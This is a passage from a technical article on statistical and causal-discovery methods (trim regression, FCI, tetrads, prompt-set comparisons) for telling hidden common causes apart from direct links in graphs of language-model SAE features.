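where $b$ is the bias from the hidden causes and $\nu$ is noise that is uncorrelated with $X$. Data on $X$ and $y$ determine only the sum $\beta+b$. To separate them, the method assumes that $\beta$ is sparse and that $b$ is small and spread over many components.

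The method first decomposes the data matrix as $X = UDV^\top$, where $D$ contains the singular values $d_k$, and lowers every singular value above the median to the median:

$$\tilde d_k = \min(d_k, \text{median}), \qquad F = U\,\text{diag}(\tilde d_k/d_k)\,U^\top$$

It then multiplies both $X$ and $y$ by $F$ and runs an ordinary lasso regression on the result.

An example shows why this works for broad causes. Suppose $H$ drives 100 features as before, with $X_j = H + \varepsilon_j$, and also drives a further component $y = H + \text{noise}$. The bias in each feature's coefficient is then 1/101. Together, these small coefficients account for a variance of 0.99 in $y$ before trimming, but only 0.0098 after. If one feature also had a real effect of 0.5 on $y$, the variance from that effect would fall only from 0.5 to 0.25. The lasso can therefore find the real link far more easily.

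Trimming helps much less when the hidden cause affects only a few features. If $H$ drives $y$ and only two of the 100 features, and the other 98 are independent with the same variance, the bias is 1/3 for each of the two. Trimming reduces the bias's contribution from 0.67 to 0.44, and the lasso would still produce two strong false links.

Wang and Shojaie (2021), in *Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Point Process Networks with Hidden Nodes*, adapted trim regression to spike trains and called the result hp-trim. In their model, a Hawkes process, each neuron's firing rate at a given moment depends on the past spikes of the others:

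$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \sum_h \delta_{ih}\,z_h(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ summarises the past spikes of recorded neuron $j$, weighting recent ones more heavily, and $z_h(t)$ does the same for hidden neuron $h$. Because causes must come before effects, the coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ have a direction, unlike the entries of $S$. Wang and Shojaie argue that the bias is likely to be small in such a network. Activity can stay stable only if the total input to each neuron is limited. If the hidden input also affects many recorded neurons, the squared length of $b$ is of order $1/p$. They prove that under these conditions the method recovers the true links as the recording gets longer, however many neurons are hidden.

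They simulated 200 neurons and recorded half of them. For comparison, they ran an ordinary lasso, which ignores hidden neurons, and an adapted version of HIVE, which estimates the hidden neurons' influence and projects it out. HIVE assumes hidden and recorded influences follow unrelated (orthogonal) patterns. The results below are for the longer recordings, and all counts are approximate.

| Simulation | Method | True links found | False links |
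|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE's assumption violated (200 true links) | hp-trim | nearly all | 50 |
| | Ordinary lasso | half | 50 |
| | Ordinary lasso, weaker penalty | all | 400 |
| | HIVE | half | 50 |
| HIVE's assumption satisfied (100 true links) | hp-trim | all | 50 |
| | HIVE, number of hidden factors known | all | almost none |
| | HIVE, number of hidden factors estimated | 40 | 100 |

Wang and Shojaie found that hp-trim worked much better than ignoring the hidden neurons, but between a fifth and a third of the links it reported were still false. HIVE was better only when its assumption held and it received the correct number of hidden factors, which a researcher would rarely know.

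They also applied hp-trim to 25 neurons recorded from one mouse. When they hid 5, 10 or 15 of these and reran the method, every link it found was also in the graph for all 25, so hiding neurons created no new links. This check can't reveal false links caused by neurons outside the recording, because those are hidden in every run.

### Would this work for SAE features?

All of these tests used simulated data, stock returns or neurons, so the case for applying the methods to language models depends on how well SAE features meet the conditions. Some hidden causes in a language model are broad enough, such as the divisor in RMSNorm and probably the language of the text. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied is a less clear case because it involves dozens of features but only a few per cent of each dictionary.

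Most hidden causes are probably narrower. A topic such as tennis or contract law may drive a handful of features, and there are thousands of topics. For causes like these, $\xi$ is large and trimming has little effect. The feature graph for Gemma 2 27B contained a cluster of nine features for possessive pronouns. If they were equally connected and separate from the rest, the programme would represent the cluster as a hidden cause if $\gamma$ were above 1/7 and as 36 direct links if it were below. The covariance matrix could not show which was correct. According to the rejoinder, Wainwright suggested that extra structure in $L$ might allow accurate estimates from fewer samples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues sketch a penalty that could use such structure, for example when each hidden variable affects few recorded ones, but it would not show whether a cluster like this one came from a hidden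 cause or direct links.

Direct links may also be too concentrated, because a feature in an early layer can feed hundreds of later ones. A single recorded feature with 100 direct links raises $\mu$ to at least 11, so $\xi$ would have to be below 1/22.

SAE features are not Gaussian, but this is less of a problem when the hidden cause is a topic that is either present or absent. If the features are independent given the topic, linear adjustment for it removes all of their correlation, however skewed their activations are, and the topic adds exactly one to the rank of $L$. A hidden property that varies by degrees is harder to handle. SAE features often respond to separate parts of a scale, as Bhalla and colleagues found for temperature. Each feature's average activation then follows a different curve along the scale, so linear adjustment for temperature leaves much of the dependence between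 features in place. Ten such features may need an $L$ of rank close to ten to account for one hidden cause, so the rank no longer equals the number of hidden causes and may not be low. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left non-Gaussian variables as an open problem.

Covariances between rarely firing features are hard to estimate because two unrelated ones seldom fire on the same token. The order-$p$ sample size assumes Gaussian data, in which every sample is informative about every pair. Researchers can easily collect billions of tokens of text, but even that may not be enough for rare features.

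The convex programme is also hard to solve at this scale. In 2012, the best solvers handled several thousand variables. A single matrix for 131,000 features has 17 billion entries and takes about 69 gigabytes in single precision, and a solver has to factorise such matrices repeatedly. Screening out weakly correlated pairs, which made the Gemma graph feasible, would discard the many weak correlations that reveal a broad hidden cause. Trimming scales better, since it needs one decomposition of the data and then a separate regression for each feature. It may be the more practical first step for a large SAE, provided it is used against broad causes and not expected to remove false links within small groups of related features.

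## Can a causal discovery algorithm mark a link as confounded?

Sparse-plus-low-rank methods and trimming correct for hidden causes across the whole graph at once. A causal discovery algorithm works link by link and tries to determine whether B affects C, C affects B, or a hidden variable affects both. The classic algorithms use the pattern of conditional independences in the data, because different causal graphs imply different patterns.

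Two assumptions connect patterns of independence in the data to causal graphs. Under the Markov assumption, a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. Under faithfulness, the only independences in the data are those the causal graph implies.

The PC algorithm, a standard method of this kind, also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2011) shows how this assumption can produce a wrong graph. In its example, one hidden variable affects $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another affects $X_2$ and $X_3$. The only independence in the data is between $X_1$ and $X_3$. PC returns $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$, the only graph without hidden variables that fits, but neither $X_1$ nor $X_3$ affects $X_2$.

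### Reading a partial ancestral graph

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows any number of hidden variables. Its output is a partial ancestral graph (PAG), in which each end of an edge has an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. An arrowhead at C means that C does not cause B, a tail at B means that B causes C, and a circle means that the data leave the matter open. If the data do not come from a filtered sample, the common edges have these meanings:

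| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B → C | B causes C, directly or through other components |
| B ↔ C | neither causes the other, and a hidden variable affects both |
| B o→ C | C does not cause B, but B may cause C or a hidden variable may affect both |
| B o–o C | the data do not settle any of this |
| no edge | B and C are independent after adjustment for some set of recorded variables |

In the example with $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, FCI returns $X_1$ o→ $X_2$ ←o $X_3$, which is less informative than PC's graph but correct.

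Colombo and colleagues describe the algorithm in five steps:

1. Connect every pair of variables with o–o. For each pair, search for a set of their current neighbours that makes the two independent, starting with small sets. If one exists, delete the edge and store the set.
2. Find every triple X–Y–Z in which X and Z are not connected. If Y is not in the stored set for X and Z, put arrowheads at Y on both edges.
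3. Use these arrowheads to list further variables that might separate a connected pair, test sets of those, and delete more edges. Then turn all marks back into circles.
4. Repeat step 2 on the new graph.
5. Apply ten further rules until none of them changes a mark.

Step 3 is necessary because some pairs of variables become independent only after adjustment for a variable that is adjacent to neither. One rule in step 5, as given in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016), applies when an edge from A has an arrowhead at B, the edge between B and C still has a circle at B, and A and C are not connected. The edge between B and C then becomes B → C, because step 4 would already have placed an arrowhead at B on that edge if one belonged there. According to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent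 Confounding* (2026), the original rules found every arrowhead that the data determine, and six later rules completed the set of tails.

### How a double-headed edge arises

Suppose that component A affects B, component D affects C, and a hidden variable H affects both B and C:

$$B = A + H + \varepsilon_B, \qquad C = D + H + \varepsilon_C$$

A, D, H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. For each pair of recorded variables, the table gives the ordinary correlation and the partial correlation given the other two.

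| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| C and D | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0 | −0.32 |
| B and D | 0 | −0.32 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.20 |

The precision matrix connects all six pairs because it also adjusts for shared effects. FCI tests smaller adjustment sets first and finds that the pairs A and C, A and D, and B and D are independent without any adjustment. It deletes their edges and stores an empty set for each, which leaves A–B–C–D.

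A and C are not connected, and B is not in their stored set, so FCI puts arrowheads at B on the edges from A and C. B and D are not connected either, and C is not in their stored set, so C gets arrowheads on the edges from B and D. The edge between B and C now has an arrowhead at each end:

$$A \;\circ\!\!\rightarrow B \leftrightarrow C \leftarrow\!\!\circ\; D$$

If B affected C, A would influence C through B, so A and C would be correlated. If C affected B, D and B would be correlated in the same way. Neither correlation exists, so the dependence between B and C must come from a hidden variable. A and D are also independent, which rules out a shared cause of the two, since that would make A correlate with C through D. Colombo and colleagues use the same structure to show why FCI needs a new kind of graph. No graph with only one-way arrows between the four recorded variables implies exactly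 these independences.

If the correlation of 0.33 between B and C came from an effect of B on C, A and C would have a correlation of 0.58 × 0.33 = 0.19. With 1,000 independent samples, the standard error is about 0.03, so the test could distinguish a correlation of 0.19 from zero.

Without A and D, only the dependent pair B and C remains. Their correlation of 0.33 could come from a hidden cause, an effect of B on C with a slope of one third, or the reverse. For Gaussian data, these three explanations imply the same joint distribution, and FCI returns B o–o C. With A but not D, FCI returns A o→ B ←o C, which rules out an effect of B on C but not of C on B. If B comes from an earlier layer, C cannot affect it, so layer order can make up for the missing D.

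### When the marks fail

A hidden cause does not always produce a double-headed edge. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *FoundCause* that if B affects C and a hidden variable affects both, a correct PAG never has a double-headed edge between B and C. If we add a direct effect of B on C to the example, A and C become dependent whatever we adjust for. FCI then returns B o→ C and a new edge A o→ C, although A affects C only through B. An edge in a PAG is therefore not necessarily a direct link.

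FCI can also rule out confounding of a link. Suppose two independent components both affect B, and each becomes independent of C after adjusting for B. The rule from step 5 then gives B → C. B and C cannot have a hidden common cause, because if they did, adjusting for B would have made the two components dependent on C.

Both conclusions need a component that affects B and is otherwise unrelated to C. Such components may be rare in a language model, where every activation depends on the same prompt and properties such as the language of the text affect many features. Suppose that A and C share a weak, unrecorded cause that gives them a correlation of 0.01. With 1,000 samples, the test would usually miss this correlation and FCI would still find the double-headed edge. With a million independent samples, the correlation is ten standard errors from zero, so FCI keeps the edge between A and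 C and can no longer infer the arrowhead at B, even though that arrowhead is correct.

### Tetrads and rank

Independence tests reveal nothing about the earlier example in which one hidden property $H$ drives four features. Every pair stays dependent whatever one adjusts for, so FCI returns six o–o edges. The covariances themselves are more informative. If $X_i = w_i H + \varepsilon_i$ with independent noise, each covariance is $\sigma_{ij} = w_i w_j \text{Var}(H)$, and therefore

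$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34} - \sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} = 0$$

The products $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$, $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}$ and $\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$ all equal $w_1w_2w_3w_4\text{Var}(H)^2$, so the difference between any two of them is zero. Such a difference is called a tetrad. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) traces this structure to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1914.

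Tetrads can help find the masked link from the earlier example, where a hidden cause made the precision matrix omit the only real link (between features 1 and 2) and show five false ones. The covariance is 0.3125 for features 1 and 2, 0.75 for features 3 and 4, and 0.625 for the other four pairs. The product $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$ is 0.23, while the other two products are both 0.39. One hidden cause can't explain this mismatch, so either features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4 must have an extra link. A fifth child of $H$ shows that the link is between features 1 and 2, because all tetrads vanish for features 1, 3, 4 and 5, but not for 1, 2, 3 and 5.

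Vanishing tetrads do not prove that there is a hidden cause. They also vanish if feature 1 drives the other three, although those three are then independent after adjustment for feature 1. Tetrads vanish too when four features all support one another with equal strength, because their covariances are equal. Methods based on tetrads attribute such a group to a hidden cause because direct links among all four features would produce vanishing tetrads only if their strengths were finely balanced.

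Filtering the data can have the same effect. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* describes an "inverse Tetrad" structure, in which four independent variables become dependent because the sample includes only cases where their weighted sum falls within a certain range. For Gaussian variables, the product of the three pairwise covariances among any three variables is positive under a single hidden cause but negative under this kind of filtering. This matters for features because researchers often choose prompts or tokens by the features' activations.

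A tetrad is the determinant of a 2×2 block of the covariance matrix, such as the one with features 1 and 4 as rows and features 2 and 3 as columns. If it is zero, the block has rank 1 instead of 2. A 2010 theorem by Seth Sullivant and colleagues generalises this to linear models. For two sets of recorded variables, the rank of their covariance block equals the smallest number of variables, hidden or recorded, that can block all the paths along which the sets come to vary together, unless coefficients happen to cancel. Detecting that $k$ hidden variables account for the dependence requires at least $k+1$ variables in each set, because a smaller block cannot have a rank above $k$.

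Later methods search for low-rank blocks, add a hidden variable for each block that recorded variables can't explain, and then look for structure among the hidden variables. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) can locate several hidden variables as one unit. In one example, it can locate a pair partly because the pair has three recorded children. *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) extends the idea to non-linear hierarchies. *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (2024) covers discrete variables, which would suit features recorded only as on or off, but it leaves to future work the direct links between recorded variables that a feature graph is meant to show.

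*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-based latent causal discovery (RLCD) to find the interests behind answers to a career questionnaire. For example, people who would like to study animal behaviour also tend to want to conduct biological research, because one interest drives both answers. A second program then named variables whose labels the researchers had removed, and it did about as well using the learned graph as using the documented one. This is indirect evidence that the learned graph is good. Questionnaires are also a favourable case, since their designers write several items for each trait.

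Tetrads are harder to use with SAE features. Like the low-rank part of the precision matrix, they work better for a topic that is either present or absent than for a property that varies by degrees. There are also about $10^{19}$ sets of four among 131,000 features, so a researcher would have to choose candidate groups first, for instance from the clusters in a sparse graph.

### A PAG from attention

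Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, ran an algorithm of this family inside a transformer. Their nodes are the tokens of a single input, not components. An attention layer multiplies a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of attention weights by a matrix $\mathbf{V}$ with one row of values per token, so its output is $\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{V}$. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated with equal variance, the covariance between tokens in the output is

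$$\mathbf{C}_Z = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top$$

They take $\mathbf{A}$ from the last attention layer, convert $\mathbf{C}_Z$ into partial correlations, and use these to test for independence in an algorithm related to FCI that also produces a PAG. The method needs only one input because the attention matrix takes the place of a sample.

The researchers used the graphs to explain predictions. For each prediction, their program searches for the smallest set of tokens whose removal changes it. For 60-token film reviews that a BERT model had classified as positive or negative, these sets contained 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that use attention weights directly. For one negative review, the program selected "bad" and "but", while the other methods selected "bad" with "pizza" or "cinema". The researchers also tested a film recommender, where hidden variables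 could represent a user's intentions. The program's sets were smaller than those of the simplest attention method in about 25% of sessions and larger in about 10%.

These results show that the explanations are compact, but they do not test whether the double-headed edges are correct. The assumption about the values is also doubtful, because earlier layers have already moved information between tokens. In the extreme case where every token attends only to itself in the last layer, $\mathbf{A}$ is the identity matrix and the method finds no links, whatever the earlier layers did. For a graph of components, the correlations would have to come from many prompts, because the attention matrix relates positions and has no entries for features.

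### Learning the graph with neural networks

Two recent general methods replace the sequence of independence tests with a trained model. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2025) represents each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, and treats a correlation between two noise terms as a hidden common cause. The noise terms correspond to the $U_i$ that stood for the unrecorded part of the forward pass. The method, DCCD-CONF, can run on observational data alone but is designed to use data from interventions as well. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts all influences on it, including hidden ones, so a link from B to C that remains under an intervention on B cannot be due to confounding.

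DCCD-CONF looks for the graph that makes all the data most likely, with a penalty for each link. It alternates between adjusting the links and the neural networks that represent the causal functions, and re-estimating the noise covariance with a procedure taken from the graphical lasso. The model assumes Gaussian noise and allows loops, which a transformer's forward pass doesn't have.

Most of the simulations had 10 variables and 500 samples per intervention. With interventions on every variable, DCCD-CONF recovered non-linear graphs better than all the methods it was compared with, whether there were two hidden confounders or eight. A method for linear systems did slightly better when the system was nearly linear. With fewer than three interventions, all the methods performed about equally, so most of DCCD-CONF's advantage depends on interventional data.

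Sethuraman and Fekri tested DCCD-CONF on real data from melanoma cells, with interventions on 61 genes. They had no true graph for comparison, so they measured how well the model predicted unseen interventions. In the control condition, the loss was 1.375 for DCCD-CONF, 1.385 for the linear method and 1.465 for a similar non-linear method that does not model confounders. They take the results as a sign that confounders are common in real systems. The difference between DCCD-CONF and the linear method is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.10 for DCCD-CONF), although the gaps were larger in the other two conditions.

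FoundCause, the model that Blöbaum and colleagues present, uses only observational data. It is a transformer with about 139 million parameters, which they trained on simulated datasets with known causal graphs. Given a new table of data, it outputs a probability for each directed link and, separately, a probability that each pair has a hidden common cause. For the second output, the model contains a set of learned vectors, each representing a possible hidden cause. It estimates the probability $S_{ik}$ that cause $k$ affects variable $i$ and combines these into

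$$C_{ij} = 1 - \prod_k (1 - S_{ik}S_{jk})$$

It then adjusts the result using simple statistics of the pair.

FoundCause was the best on average at finding directed links in 14 benchmark datasets with up to 46 variables, though only narrowly on the $F_1$ score (0.531 against 0.516 for the next best). $F_1$ combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that are reported, and 1 is perfect. Scores for finding confounded pairs were much lower. Blöbaum and colleagues compared FoundCause with FCI and with CDFM, another pretrained model:

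| Test | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data like the training data | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Five networks with some well-connected variables hidden | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 14 benchmark datasets with random variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

If a method's precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.3 means that 70% of the pairs it flags are not confounded and that it misses 70% of the confounded pairs. FCI can't mark a pair as confounded when one variable also causes the other, but excluding such pairs raises its scores only to 0.209, 0.228 and 0.075. FCI did best when the hidden variables had several children, the case most like a broad property of the prompt. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained FoundCause without the part that detects confounders, its $F_1$ for directed links rose to 0.571.

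### The cost with thousands of variables

Step 3 of FCI becomes infeasible when a variable has more than about 25 candidates for adjustment, because 25 candidates already give over 33 million sets to test. Colombo and colleagues propose Really Fast Causal Inference (RFCI), which skips this step and makes a few extra tests before it places arrowheads. Its graphs can contain extra edges, but the arrowheads and tails are still correct if the independence tests are. With perfect tests, RFCI's output had an extra edge for only six of 3,000 small simulated graphs. With about 450 recorded variables, RFCI took about 40 seconds and the fastest versions of FCI took about 10,000 seconds, even excluding runs that exceeded eight hours.

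The largest simulations of DCCD-CONF had 80 variables, and Blöbaum and colleagues trained FoundCause on tables with at most 50, far fewer than the number of features in a large SAE. Even if all features in a 131,000-feature SAE were independent, about 86 million pairs would still be linked by chance after the first round of independence tests at the 1% significance level that Colombo and colleagues used. A more realistic plan is to pick a few target features. *Coordinated Multi-Neighborhood Learning on a Directed Acyclic Graph* (2024) learns only the neighbourhoods of chosen variables and uses FCI's rules to orient the edges consistently between them.

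### Deterministic relations break the tests

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists three ways faithfulness can fail. Two paths can cancel each other, as with the masked link. A variable can depend on two others only in combination, as when a feature fires if exactly one of two others does. One variable can also be an exact function of another, which is a particular problem in a neural network.

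*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a case of the third kind, in which X affects Y, Y affects Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Knowing X fixes Y, so Y and Z are independent given X. X and Z are also independent given Y, because X affects Z only through Y. The PC algorithm therefore deletes the X-Z and Y-Z edges, leaving Z with no cause. FCI starts with the same tests, so it makes the same mistake. In a language model, X could be a feature, Y its copy in the next layer, and Z a later feature that depends on the copy.

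Even an approximate copy of a feature can make the algorithm miss a link. Let $C = B + \varepsilon$, where B and the noise have variance 1, and let B′ be a near-duplicate of B with a correlation of 0.99. B and C have a correlation of 0.71, but adjusting for B′ leaves only 2% of B's variance and lowers the partial correlation to 0.14. With 200 samples per feature, as in the Gemma 2 27B experiment, a test at the 1% level would usually miss this correlation. The algorithm would then probably delete both the edge between B and C and the edge between B′ and C, since B′ and C really are independent given B. With 1,000 independent samples, the test would usually detect the correlation of 0.14, but no number of samples solves the problem for exact copies. The proof by Colombo and colleagues that FCI finds the right graph in large samples excludes exact copies because it requires all partial correlations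 to stay below a fixed limit less than 1.

SAEs also create exact relations among features. Each GPT-2 dictionary of Delisle and Tan computes 3,072 features from a 768-dimensional activation. Before $\sigma$, each feature's value is a linear function of those 768 numbers plus a constant, so at least 2,304 of the values are exact linear combinations of the others plus a constant. Setting most features to zero weakens these relations, because 64 active features do not generally determine the whole activation. But if a TopK SAE always has exactly $k$ active features and the researcher records only whether each one fires, the states of all the other features determine whether a given feature fires.

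Recording more components can remove hidden causes, but it makes this problem worse, because adjusting for all the earlier activations would leave no variation in a later feature. The tests work only because the unrecorded part of the network acts as noise, and hidden common causes come from that same part.

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews earlier methods that try to handle deterministic relations. Some remove the variables that other variables determine, and others add tests for cases where two variables carry the same information about a third. It notes that these methods do not consider hidden confounders, which are also part of the problem here.

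Another approach is to merge near-duplicates into one node. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail within a group of nearly identical variables, such as neighbouring points on a weather grid, and still hold between groups. For SAE features, this would mean treating copies of a feature, or the tiles that share one direction, as a single vector and testing independence between vectors. This would avoid the error with B and B′ and reduce the number of nodes, but it would not help when the recorded groups jointly determine a later feature.

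## Can changing the prompts or the recorded components reveal a hidden cause?

The methods so far use one fixed sample of activations. A researcher can also choose different prompts, or rerun the model on the same prompts and record more of its components. Either change can reveal a hidden cause, even if the researcher doesn't intervene on any activations.

### Why a complete set of causes gives the same fit on any prompts

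A trained network's weights don't change while it runs. If $X_1, \dots, X_k$ are all the direct causes of a component $B$, then

$$B = g(X_1, \dots, X_k)$$

with the same function $g$ for news reports, legal contracts and computer code. A researcher who has recorded every direct cause and fitted the right kind of function will therefore get the same fit on every set of prompts, with no residual. Real feature graphs always leave a residual because they omit most of the network, so a residual alone is not informative. A fit that changes between prompt sets is more useful, because it means that a cause is missing or that the fitted function has the wrong form.

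*Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) points out that comparing effects across environments detects confounding only if the true effect is the same in all of them. This excludes many real settings, since a treatment may work better in one hospital than in another. In a neural network, fixed weights keep the effect the same across prompts, as long as the list of causes also includes things like attention patterns and the RMSNorm divisor.

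Suppose a hidden property $H$ drives A and a later component B, with $A = H + \varepsilon_A$ and $B = H + \varepsilon_B$, where the noise terms have variance 1. If $H$ has variance $\sigma^2$, regressing B on A gives a slope of $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. The table compares this with a network in which A affects B, with $B = 0.5A$ plus independent noise of variance 1.5.

| Variance of $H$ | Variance of A | Slope (residual variance), hidden cause only | Slope (residual variance), direct link only |
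|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 (1.5) | 0.5 (1.5) |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 (1.8) | 0.5 (1.5) |

For Gaussian data, the first prompt set cannot distinguish the two networks. In the second set, the slope rises only if there is a hidden cause. With 1,000 independent samples per prompt set, the difference of 0.3 is nine standard errors.

The change in slope shows that something is missing, but not that the link is spurious. A direct effect of 0.5 and a hidden cause that varies only in the second prompt set would together produce the same numbers. Any direct effect between −1 and 0.5 can reproduce both rows with a suitable hidden cause.

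The test can't detect a hidden cause whose distribution is the same in every prompt set. It also fails if A measures $H$ almost perfectly. If the noise in A has a variance of 0.01, the slope only rises from 0.990 to 0.998, although the link is just as spurious as before.

### Running the test on a feature graph

For a graph of SAE features, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect several prompt sets that differ in language, subject or format, and use the same SAE for all of them.
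2. For each component, select neighbours that come earlier in the computation. Features of the same activation vector can't affect one another, so a regression between them may change for any reason.
3. Refit the regression on each prompt set, without the lasso penalty and on fresh data. A penalty of 0.1 would turn a true slope of 0.5 into 0.45 when A has variance 2 and 0.48 when it has variance 5, which would look like a real change.
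4. Divide the difference between each pair of coefficients by its standard error. Tokens from one document are not independent, so estimate the standard error by resampling whole documents.
5. Apply the fit from one prompt set to the others and compare the mean and variance of the residuals. A missing cause that is unrelated to the recorded ones can change these without changing any coefficient.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.
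7. Repeat the test with a more flexible function for every link that changed.

The correction in step 6 matters for a large graph. The feature graph for Gemma 2 27B had 57,047 edges. With one test per edge, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a difference of about 4.9 standard errors. That experiment used 200 samples per feature. With that many, the difference in the table would be only about 4.0 standard errors, so the test would usually miss it.

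Step 7 is necessary because a straight line fitted to a nonlinear function changes with the range of the data. Suppose that $B = \max(0, A)$ and there is no hidden cause. If A is Gaussian with variance 1, the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.50 when A has a mean of 0 and 0.84 when it has a mean of 1.

Even with the right functional form, the missing cause need not be a common cause of A and B. If an attention head copies A to B with a weight $a$, then $B = aA$, and the slope changes whenever the prompts change the typical value of $a$. The attention weight is a missing cause of B, but it needn't affect A. A changed slope is therefore a reason to look for an unrecorded variable, which may be a confounder or may only strengthen or weaken a real link.

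### Shifts that occur together

If a hidden cause affects many components, their fits should change on the same prompt sets. Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, use this pattern to find out which variables share a hidden cause. In their linear example, a hidden $Z$ affects $X$ with strength $\alpha$ and $Y$ with strength $\gamma$, while $X$ affects $Y$ with strength $\beta$. The regression of $Y$ on $X$ then has the slope

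$$\beta + \frac{\alpha\gamma\,\sigma_Z^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_Z^2}$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the noise in $X$. A change in $\sigma_Z^2$ alters both the distribution of $X$ and the slope. (The formula printed in the paper omits the term $\beta\alpha^2\sigma_Z^2$ from the covariance, which leads it to name an exception at $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = \gamma$ that does not exist.)

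For each variable, the CoCo algorithm tests whether the variable's distribution given its recorded causes differs between each pair of contexts, which here would be prompt sets. It groups together the contexts where it finds no difference. It then measures how closely two variables' groupings match, using their mutual information, and compares the result with the value expected if the groupings were independent. Variables whose groupings match are clustered into sets that probably share a hidden cause.

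CoCo needs many contexts, because shifts can coincide by chance. If two unrelated variables each change in one of ten contexts, they will change in the same one 10% of the time. If each changes in two of the ten, both changes will coincide only once in 45 cases.

In simulations, typically with ten variables and ten contexts, CoCo found confounded pairs much more accurately than FCI, even when FCI treated the context as an additional variable. CoCo failed, as expected, when nothing shifted or when nearly every context differed. Mameche and colleagues made the task easier for all the methods by supplying the correct class of possible graphs.

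They also tested CoCo on measurements of eleven molecules in human immune cells under nine conditions. When they hid a molecule called PKC, which affects several of the others, CoCo found a hidden cause and all of its links, plus two false links. They then hid each of the other molecules in turn as a control. CoCo always reported a hidden cause for one pair, Raf and Mek, but this may be a real confounder that nobody measured. Apart from that, it made only one error.

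### What one prompt reveals about another

Karlsson and Krijthe developed a test that also works when true effects differ between environments. Suppose that the average of $H$ varies between prompt sets, and take two prompts, $i$ and $j$, from the same set. If $H$ drives A and B, the value of A on prompt $j$ gives a hint of how high $H$ tends to be in that set. This helps predict B on prompt $i$, even after adjustment for A on prompt $i$. If A affects B and nothing is hidden, it doesn't help. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is a hidden confounder exactly when

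$$A_j \not\perp B_i \mid A_i$$

where the symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The general version also adjusts for recorded common causes on both prompts. It requires that B does not affect A, which layer order guarantees if B comes later.

In the earlier example, suppose $H$ has variance 1 within each prompt set and its average has variance 1 across sets. The partial correlation between $A_j$ and $B_i$ is then 0.16, whereas it would be zero for a direct link. The sample size for this test is the number of prompt sets. With one pair of prompts from each set, a test at the 1% level would need about 270 sets for a 50% chance of detecting the hidden cause. Karlsson and Krijthe report that their procedure usually gave the right answer on simulated data and on partly simulated data about twins, especially when the confounding was strong.

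The two methods share some assumptions, and not all of them suit a language model.

| Assumption | Method | In a network with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| The causal graph is the same in every context | Both | Holds if the graph includes every link that is active on any of the prompts |
| The mechanisms of different variables change independently | Both | Component mechanisms never change, but properties of the text often change together |
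| Any two contexts share a given mechanism more often than not | CoCo | Holds for components, but for properties of the text only if the prompt sets differ in few of them |
| Hidden variables have no causes of their own | CoCo | Reasonable for properties of the prompt, but not for components in middle layers |
| Every mechanism varies across environments | Karlsson and Krijthe | False for components, but the test can still work if the distribution of the hidden cause varies |

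Independent changes are probably the hardest condition to meet. Moving from web text to computer code changes the vocabulary, punctuation, language and subject at once, so thousands of features would shift together. CoCo might then attribute all the shifts to one hidden cause. Larger samples make this worse because the tests can then detect tiny differences between any two natural datasets. If every context ends up in its own group, the groupings contain no information. Prompt sets that differ in one property at a time would suit the method better.

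For a network, comparing the fits directly is simpler than either method and needs only two prompt sets. But CoCo groups the affected components, which gives a researcher a better idea of what to look for.

### Training features on correlated concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied how often concepts occur together in text. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They repeated some sentences to set the correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, at levels from 0 to 1. On each version of the data, they trained several types of SAE and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the labels. The underlying models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed fixed.

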